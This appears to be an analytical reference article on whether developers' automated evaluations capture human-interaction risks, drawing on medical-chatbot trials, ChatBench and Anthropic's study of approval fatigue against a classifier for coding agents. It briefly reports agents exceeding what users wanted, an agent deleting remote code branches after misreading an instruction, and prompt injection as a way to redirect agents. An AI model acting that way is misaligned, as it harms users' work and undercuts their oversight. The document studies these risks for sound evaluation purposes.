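# Do AI developers' automated evaluations capture the risks of human use?

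## What do developers test automatically, and which risks need a person present?

In an automated evaluation, software supplies an AI system's inputs and grades its outputs, with no person using the system. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests throughout development and publish many of the scores when they release a model. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide to automated evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the accompanying notice, describes such tests as a common tool that is particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

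A human-interaction risk is a risk of harm that depends on how people use, understand or respond to an AI system, and not only on its output. For example, a person might leave a fact out of a question, misread a correct answer, or stop checking work that has been right so far. Whether a test without people can capture such a risk depends on what the test contains.

### How an automated evaluation works

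*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the parts of an automated evaluation. A task is one test with a defined input and success criteria. Software gives the input to the model, and each attempt is a trial. Testers run several trials of each task because the model's output varies between runs. The transcript is the full record of a trial. An automated grader, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model with written criteria, scores the transcript or the end result, and the software combines the scores across tasks.

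In one of the guide's examples, a customer-service agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through at no more than 100, and that the conversation took ten turns or fewer. A language model then grades the transcript against a rubric for whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Because no real customer takes part, the test can detect sympathetic wording but can't show whether a person would feel reassured or would misunderstand when the money will arrive.

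How the software combines the trials also matters. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed), and the second figure is the one that matters to a repeat customer. Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had no exactly reproducible answer. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%.

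### Four forms of test

Automated evaluations differ mainly in where the user's messages come from. The oldest form is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions or of single prompts with free-form answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with its flagship model in September, includes one such set. Attacker models wrote the prompts, on biological, violent and cybersecurity subjects, to trick earlier OpenAI models into giving harmful help. The score is the share of prompts the new model refuses.

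A scripted conversation extends the single-prompt test over several messages. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. Single prompts and scripted conversations are both scripted input, meaning that the tester sets the words before the test and doesn't change them in response to the model's answers.

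In some automated tests, a language model plays a user and responds to what the system under test says. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions, is the largest recent example. It takes 809 measures of good or bad model behaviour from 26 benchmarks and adds scenarios with teenage and adult characters. Simulated users held six-turn conversations with ten leading models, six conversations for each measure and model, or 48,540 in total. Another language model judged every conversation. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, and avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for that. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases (a Cohen's kappa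 of 0.667, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI uses a simulated attacker that reads each reply and changes its approach, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

The fourth form starts from real conversations. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays the opening of past conversations to a new model and grades its next reply. OpenAI also builds what it calls Production Benchmarks from difficult cases in its production data that its existing models had not yet handled well. The company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It runs these benchmarks with the surrounding safeguards switched off to test the model's own behaviour.

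### Why developers rely on automated tests

The most obvious reason to automate tests is speed. A developer can run thousands of tasks after every change to the code, before any customer uses the result. Anthropic contrasts this with monitoring a live product, which shows how people really behave but only after problems have reached them, and with experiments that give two groups of customers different versions, which need days or weeks to produce a clear answer.

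Automated tests are also repeatable, which matters at least as much. If two versions of a model face the same inputs and the same grader, the tester can attribute a difference in score to the models, apart from random variation between runs. A second group of volunteers would never ask quite the same questions as the first. Automation also allows broader coverage. People would need about 8,000 hours to hold the conversations in ImpactBench at ten minutes each, and they would have to start again for the next model.

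Automated tests also expose nobody to harm. OpenAI checks how Astra responds to users under 18 on subjects including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Studying real teenagers as they discuss these subjects with an unproven model could cause the same harms the study was meant to measure.

For many harms, the output is most of what matters. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a grader that finds them in a transcript has found the hazard. Where the harm lies in how the reader responds, evaluators may test the wrong thing because it is easier to automate. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, praises automated evaluation for its scale and consistency. It also warns that the decision to automate favours whatever a machine can easily score, which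 may be a proxy for what the evaluator cares about. The network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That check improves the grading of text, but the test still doesn't include a user.

### Risks that depend on what people do

Four short examples show the range of human-interaction risk. The first three are invented.

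- Misunderstanding: a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably muscular but that he should go to hospital if it spreads. He remembers the first half.
- Fatigue: a coding agent asks a programmer to approve each command. By the fortieth request she has stopped reading, and that command deletes a folder she needs. This decline in attention under repeated requests is approval fatigue.
- An interface effect, meaning a change in what users do or suffer that comes from the product around the model: a shopping assistant lists a product's faults above a large "buy now" button, and more people buy than would have done after reading the same text without the button.
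- Slow dependence: a person leans on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional.

A grader could pass every message in the first and third examples, and probably in the fourth. In the second, it could mark the agent down for the command but could not measure how often a tired programmer would allow it.

*Beyond Templates*, a doctoral research proposal by De Miguel Velazquez (2025), reports that 69% of real-world AI harms arose in the interaction between people and systems, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations dealt with such harms. The first figure comes from her own analysis of AI incidents, published in 2024, and the second from a review dated 2023, so neither describes the tests or products of 2026. A share of recorded harms also does not measure how likely or how severe each kind of harm is.

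Who runs a test does not determine whether people take part in it. Academics created ImpactBench, but its tests involve no human users, only experts who grade the transcripts afterwards. A developer can run a human-subject study, in which recruited and consenting people use a system while researchers measure their behaviour or what happens to them. One type is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. An independent evaluator, a tester whom the developer does not control, can use any of these methods.

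### The case against static tests

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that existing tests miss this class of harm. One of its five authors, Lama Ahmad, worked at OpenAI, so the criticism came partly from inside a developer. The other four listed affiliations with universities and research organisations. The paper raises three objections to existing tests.

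Ibrahim and colleagues first argue that most tests are static, meaning they score one reply to one prompt. Harm can build up across replies that each look harmless. For example, a slight bias would matter little in one answer but, over many, could shape how a manager hires. Warm replies can likewise lead to an unhealthy attachment over time, and some behaviours, such as a model's claims to have human desires, may appear only after a few turns. Tests that do run over several turns are often designed around a user with bad intentions, so they leave out ordinary users who are harmed by accident.

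The objection is weaker now than when they wrote, because simulated users make long, reactive tests inexpensive, but it still describes common practice. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the single-turn format remains dominant. They cite an experiment in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse on average when the same instructions arrived over several messages instead of one. The experiment measured task success, not harm, but it suggests that a single-turn score is a poor guide to behaviour in conversation.

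The second objection is that researchers or paid online workers write most prompts, yet the scores are treated as applying to everyone. People differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and models respond to those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models' refusal rates for dangerous requests varied with who seemed to be asking, and others in which models gave more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. ImpactBench partly addresses this by pairing teenage and adult characters, but a character played by a language model may not behave like the person it represents.

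Their last objection is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A grader can find manipulative language in a transcript without establishing that the language changed anyone's decision. The problem appears to extend well beyond this topic. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% did not define what they were meant to measure and only 16.0% included any statistical testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that scores on safety benchmarks often rise because models become more capable, so a developer can present general gains in capability as progress in safety.

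*SSP-Bench* (2026) shows how far a headline score can mislead even about a model's own behaviour. Five widely deployed models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored 93% or more on an established safety leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of newly generated safety prompts. The leaderboard had averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether a filter flags its output. In Google's Gemma-3 family, scores on the new prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest version tested to 85.5% for the largest, while leaderboard scores fell by about one point.

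Ibrahim and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how much harm existing tests overlook. In their view, experiments with people are needed to establish that a certain pattern in a model's replies leads to a certain harm, but developers can then search for that pattern automatically.

### Three factors in the chance of harm

A small formula makes it easier to see which part of a risk a given test measures. It is this reference's own device and comes from none of the works named above. Let c stand for a conversation up to the point where the model replies, and r for the reply. Then:

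P(harm) = Σ P(c) × P(r | c) × P(harm | c, r)

The first factor is the chance that a person produces conversation c, the second is the chance that the model gives that reply, and the third is the chance that the reply harms the person. The sum runs over all conversations and replies. In a long exchange the factors are not independent, because c includes the model's earlier replies, which affect what the person writes next. If the harm is that the person slowly comes to depend on the model, c may have to cover weeks.

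Scripted tests measure the middle factor, using conversations the tester chose. Tests with simulated users add a guess at the first factor, and replayed conversations take it from people who were talking to an older model. All four forms use the grader's opinion of the text in place of the last factor. Observing people can supply what is missing. NIST's ARIA evaluation programme includes field testing, in which people use a system as they ordinarily would, to find out what content they encounter and whether, how often and for whom it does good or harm. In the programme's pilot, NIST (2025) combined expert annotators' judgements with the testers' own perceptions.

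The formula also shows where automated tests are strongest. If a model gives wrong advice in at most 1% of cases for every kind of conversation people have with it, its error rate in use cannot exceed 1%, whatever the mix of users. Developers can establish this without volunteers, but only if their tests cover every kind of conversation. The 1% limit also does not include mistakes people make by misreading correct advice.

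A test set can understate the error rate if it omits inputs that real users send. Suppose a medical chatbot gives wrong advice for 5% of complete symptom descriptions and 40% of partial ones. The developer's test set, written by doctors, contains only complete descriptions, so the chatbot scores a 5% error rate. If half of real users leave something out, the error rate in use is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

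The same gap can reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival chatbot is wrong for 8% of complete descriptions and 15% of partial ones. It does worse on the doctors' test, but when half the descriptions are partial, its error rate in use is 11.5%, about half the first chatbot's 22.5%. Changing the product can matter as much as changing the model. If a form that prompts for missing details cuts the share of partial descriptions from a half to a fifth, the first chatbot's error rate falls from 22.5% to 12%. That 12% is still a rate of wrong advice, not of harm. If one in three people who receive wrong advice act on it and are worse off, the chance of harm by that route is 4%, but only a study of what people do after reading the advice could show whether one in three is right.

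## Does a model that answers well alone still help the people who use it?

An uplift study can test whether people who consult a model benefit from its medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran one with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They also gave the chatbots the same medical problems as the participants, with no person involved, to allow a comparison between how well each model did alone and how well people did when using it.

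### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a haemorrhage around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios included irrelevant details of the patient's life and history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

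The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses, at most two per person. In each response, the participant chose a level of care and listed the medical conditions behind that choice. The list counted as correct if at least one condition matched the answer key, even if others did not.

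The models, working alone from the full text of the scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so if 34.5% of chatbot users had named one, about 48% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right care, and people in all four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

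In their online summary of the trial, the researchers conclude that people are better off not using chatbots. That fits the results for naming conditions, but it goes too far for choosing care, such as whether to go to hospital or stay at home, because chatbot users did about as well as the control group on that task. The participants may not have noticed that they gained nothing. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

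### Where the right answer got lost

Participants didn't give the model all the facts about the symptoms, and they left some of its correct suggestions out of their answers. To separate these two problems, Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for mentions of relevant conditions.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
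|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. About 26 points of the fall from 94.9%, the models' score alone, therefore happened by the end of the conversation, and at least 34 more happened when participants wrote down their answers. Participants passed on a relevant condition from at most half of the conversations that mentioned one, since some will have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users' answers included one least often, although the margins of error overlap on both measures.

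An automated grader that checked whether a relevant condition appeared in each transcript would have passed 69% of the conversations, about twice as many as ended with a participant naming one.

The researchers then read 30 of the conversations in full, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, one participant described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion.

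The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, apparently because 16 of the 30 sampled conversations began with an incomplete message. But an incomplete opening message isn't really an error. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. The sample is also small, so even if the 30 conversations were typical, the true share of incomplete openings could be between about 36% and 70%.

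The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a well-known warning sign of such a bleed, so the difference had a medical basis, but a member of the public could hardly know that this detail would change the advice. GPT-4o could have found out by asking how the headache began. In two other conversations the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", and in two more it gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail.

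Participants also chose poorly among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points. Two participants appear to have judged the advice by how it sounded, and one of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident". Some did better. In a conversation about kidney pain, Llama 3 initially misread the symptoms, and the participant steered it back to a correct conclusion.

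### Would cheaper tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two kinds of automated evaluation would have revealed the problem in advance. For the first, they searched MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's score on the questions for each scenario with the results of the people who had used that model on that scenario, which gave 30 pairs.

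The exam score was higher than the participants' score in all 30 pairs for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. The two scores barely rose and fell together, so the exam score would be little help to a developer trying to see which topics needed work. In several pairs the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten the brain haemorrhage.

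For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran each of the 30 pairings of chatbot and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

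The researchers then fitted a line through the scenario scores to see whether simulated patients' scores predicted real people's. A slope of 1 would mean that real people scored ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. The slopes for choice of care were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order, which indicates no relationship.

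The simulated patients averaged 60.7% at naming conditions, which reproduces more than half of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. The simulation would therefore have shown a developer that conversation loses information, but not which scenarios lost the most. It reproduced none of the fall for the choice of care, where the simulated patients scored about the same as the models alone. Bean and colleagues added these tests after registering their trial plan and tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient, so the result counts against that simulation more than against simulation in general.

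### How much depends on the trial's design

The scoring probably exaggerates the headline gap. A model answering alone could list many conditions, each of which raised its chance of a match, while participants named one or two. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because models and participants each gave exactly one answer. On that measure, accuracy fell from 56.3% for models alone to just under 44.2% for people using them, a gap of about 12 points instead of 60. List length matters less when comparing the chatbot users with the control group, since people wrote both sets of answers.

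Participants were also role-playing. They received £2.25 each, were not in pain or afraid, and had nothing to lose if they answered wrongly. Someone who types a short message to finish a paid task might write much more about their own chest pain. On the other hand, participants had a doctor's account of their symptoms, which real patients don't have. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests built on pre-written cases skip the stage before such an account exists, when a patient's concern may still be vague, played down or wrongly framed. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

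The control group could search the web, so the trial measures what a chatbot adds to the tools people already have. The chatbots might have looked better against a control group with no help at all. Comparing chatbots with web search would be harder now. Search engines made limited use of AI-written summaries when the researchers collected their data, between August and October 2024, but a control group today would probably see many of them.

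*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a separate randomised trial in which participants judged how urgently a written case needed care, consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and judged again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT. Among cases that needed no professional care, the share ChatGPT's users judged correctly fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. They overestimated the urgency of these cases, whereas people in the Oxford trial underestimated urgency, but chatbots did not improve overall accuracy in either trial.

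Ada's figures also show that correct advice often failed to change participants' minds. Those who started with the wrong answer and received correct advice switched to the right one in only 37% of cases (63 of 170). The same reluctance to switch protected participants when the app was wrong. Of those who started with the right answer and received bad advice, 72% kept their answer (21 of 29).

### Exam questions with a person in between

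Medicine might be a special case, because patients have to describe their own bodies. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked for the same gap in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, one of the benchmarks developers report most often, and asked paid online participants to answer them with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked, and they earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The main study had 650 participants.

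Evaluators usually score a model on MMLU by making it reply with a single letter. Those scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words and extracted its choice afterwards, the average gap fell to 10 points. Making an automated evaluation more like ordinary use can therefore remove about half of the error without recruiting human participants.

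The free-text scores still didn't show which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. The researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if the two measured the same thing. GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8b also shrank, from 25 points when the models answered alone to 9 when participants went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between a large model and a small, cheap one might decide differently based on the results with users.

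Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts but that a participant got wrong with its help. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Most of the participants had not copied out the question. Often they asked a related one that left out something essential, such as a figure in a maths problem. So most of these losses happened before the model replied, whereas in the Oxford trial more of the loss came after it. The form of the answer may explain the difference, because a chatbot's reply to a multiple-choice question usually points to one option, while a medical chatbot leaves its user with two or three conditions to choose from.

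Overall, the chatbots helped people. When participants tried a question alone first, the chatbot's help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong. Without the chatbot, however, they had to work unaided, whereas the Oxford control group could search the web.

### When people do better with help

In the trials so far, people with a chatbot often do better than people without one, but they usually do worse than a strong model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found both effects. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved on the better of the two by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Most of the systems predate today's leading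 models, and the experiments varied widely.

If that pattern holds, better models would widen the gap between a model's score and its users' results, because the AI would outperform its users on more tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that found this gap among doctors. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

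Other results are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave 34 of 68 students access to a language model. Those students ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without access. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the assisted students gave the correct diagnosis, while none of the unassisted students did. Medical students can recognise which findings to include in a question and can weigh the model's suggestions, the two steps where the Oxford participants lost information. The cases were also hard enough to leave the students a lot of room for improvement.

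People can even outperform the model they are using. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested assistants that look up documents before they answer. People working with an assistant were more accurate than the same system alone, and with a person involved, a model with 8 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion. The smaller models gained the most, as in the meta-analysis. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern. With GPT-4o, users did better than the model alone on 15% of questions and worse on 57%, but with the weaker Llama they did better on 44% and worse on 39%. A score for the model alone can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well people do with it.

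### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Users now seem to leave out less information when a chatbot interviews them. There is much less evidence on whether people have become better at using the answers, because the newer trials do not repeat the Oxford comparison between a chatbot and ordinary search.

More medical knowledge could not have closed the gap, because the Oxford models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and a perfect model would add only about five points. Newer systems are also close to the limit on exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a score of 97.4% for Google's Gemini on US licensing questions. Models have more room to improve at choosing the right level of care, but progress there is less clear. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka,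 He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 written cases. The best model reached 74% accuracy, and newer models were not better overall.

Patient-style wording alone does not reproduce the loss either. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on 60 published cases. They got 81.8% right in a structured exam format and 78.7% when the case read like a patient's message and the model could answer freely. Errors also shifted towards underestimating urgency when the message gave little information, and towards overestimating it when the message included objective measurements. No people took part, so the researchers decided what each message contained.

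The best evidence of improvement comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with what a health professional had told the participant. The four versions that asked for more information were 27.57% more accurate on average than the user-led one, and included the right diagnosis in roughly 72% to 78% of cases. Participants reported the professional's diagnosis themselves, so some of the reported diagnoses will be wrong.

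Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information, which an interview would directly address. But most of the Oxford loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition, and the Breda study scores the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the person understood or did. The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of what an interview alone could achieve. Suppose it had raised the models' performance in conversation to the full 94.9%, and participants had still included a relevant condition in their answers only half the time the chatbot mentioned one. About 48% of final answers would then have contained a relevant condition, roughly the same share as in the control group with a search engine.

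A later Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), surveyed the users themselves. The 802 participants were adults preparing for a medical appointment, and all of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some had a chatbot with minimal instructions, while others had one that followed fixed steps: gathering background, explaining what to expect, suggesting questions and writing a summary. In surveys straight afterwards, 73.8% of those with the step-by-step chatbot felt prepared for the visit, against 57.0% of those with the minimal one. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the instructions, which a benchmark score for the model would not reflect.

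Feeling prepared is weaker evidence of benefit than making a better decision. The GPT-4o users in Oxford, for example, recommended a tool that hadn't helped them. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey, and there was no group without AI. Doctors who read the transcripts also rated the structured chatbot higher, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the users' own. If experienced doctors can't tell from a transcript which users felt well prepared, a language model grading the same transcript may not be able to either.

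Developers can also try to change what users do. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave half of 2,113 people in China short lessons on how to talk to a medical chatbot, including how to start and end a consultation. Both groups used the same chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini. Blinded raters then judged from the conversations how well each person understood their own health needs. People who had taken the lessons scored 2.95 on average, and the rest scored 2.34. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), and people in cities gained more than those in the countryside.

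## Do people keep checking an AI agent's actions when approvals pile up?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its users have to judge actions, sometimes hundreds of times a day, rather than an answer like the one a medical chatbot gives. Most coding agents ask the user before taking certain steps, but this safeguard works only if the user reads the request. Several studies published in 2026 measured how often people catch a bad request.

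### What approval prompts are for

In a coding agent, the model writes out a command, and the program around it runs the command, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can approve or deny the request, or tell the program to stop prompting for commands of that kind.

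Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may understand the user's goal but go further than the user would allow. It may misjudge what an action affects, for instance by mistaking a shared system for a test copy. Hostile instructions in a file or web page may have redirected it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March that it did not currently see this in practice. In one incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server. A user who read the approval request closely could have stopped the deletion, but a review of the finished code would have come too late.

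Nearly all requests are harmless, though, which makes it hard to keep reading them carefully. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. A user would spend more than five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command found, while approving everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Users gain nothing from reading a harmless request, and denying one delays their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, and watched automated systems less closely when busy with other tasks.

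### Why a script can't stand in for the user

In an automated evaluation of a coding agent, a script has to answer the approval prompts. A script that approves everything tests what the agent would do unsupervised, and one that denies everything tests how the agent responds to refusal. A script that denies only the dangerous commands simulates a user who catches every one of them.

None of these scripts measures how likely a real user is to stop a given command, or how much approval fatigue lowers that likelihood during a session. A fixed script applies the same rules to the fiftieth prompt as to the first. A tester could write a script that stops commands less often as the session goes on, but would need a study of people to know how quickly that rate should fall.

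### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports such a study. The company wanted to compare human approval with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

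The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline over the session fits approval fatigue, but it explains little of the overall failure. If people had kept to their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and still approved the other 874. Some people may have been used to clicking through approvals in their own work, while others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

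Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. As a second check on the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers would have caught about 5%. They might have done better with fewer requests to read, but the experiment didn't test this.

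### How much weight the result can bear

Anthropic deserves credit for running a human-subject study on its own safeguard and publishing a poor result. In the same article, the company announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. The result supported that decision, which is a reason to look closely at how the comparison worked.

The participants had little at stake. They were not working on their own code, and the study environment held nothing worth protecting. In everyday work, a careless approval can destroy a week's worth of someone's files. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and programmers at work have deadlines that may make them less careful. Higher stakes would probably have improved the human score, but it would have had to rise more than sixfold to match the classifier's.

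It is also unclear how well the testers represent working programmers. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article, but "developers" in a chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company doesn't report how much experience they had with coding agents, how many saw the dangerous command late in the session, or whether its timing was random. If people who clicked faster were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

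The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier too. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant by "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). That knowledge matters less when the command is plainly dangerous, as it was in the August experiment.

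A classifier that blocked every action would catch all the dangerous ones, so the 89% figure means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless ones. The August article doesn't give that rate. In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

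But even a low false-block rate adds up over a session. At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False blocks alone could produce that figure, so it can't show whether the blocks were correct.

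No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between people and the classifier. Anthropic had two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, test auto mode with simulated attacks, but those tests had no human users. Willison agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps would not keep them safe. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hostile instructions.

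### Approval rates in everyday use

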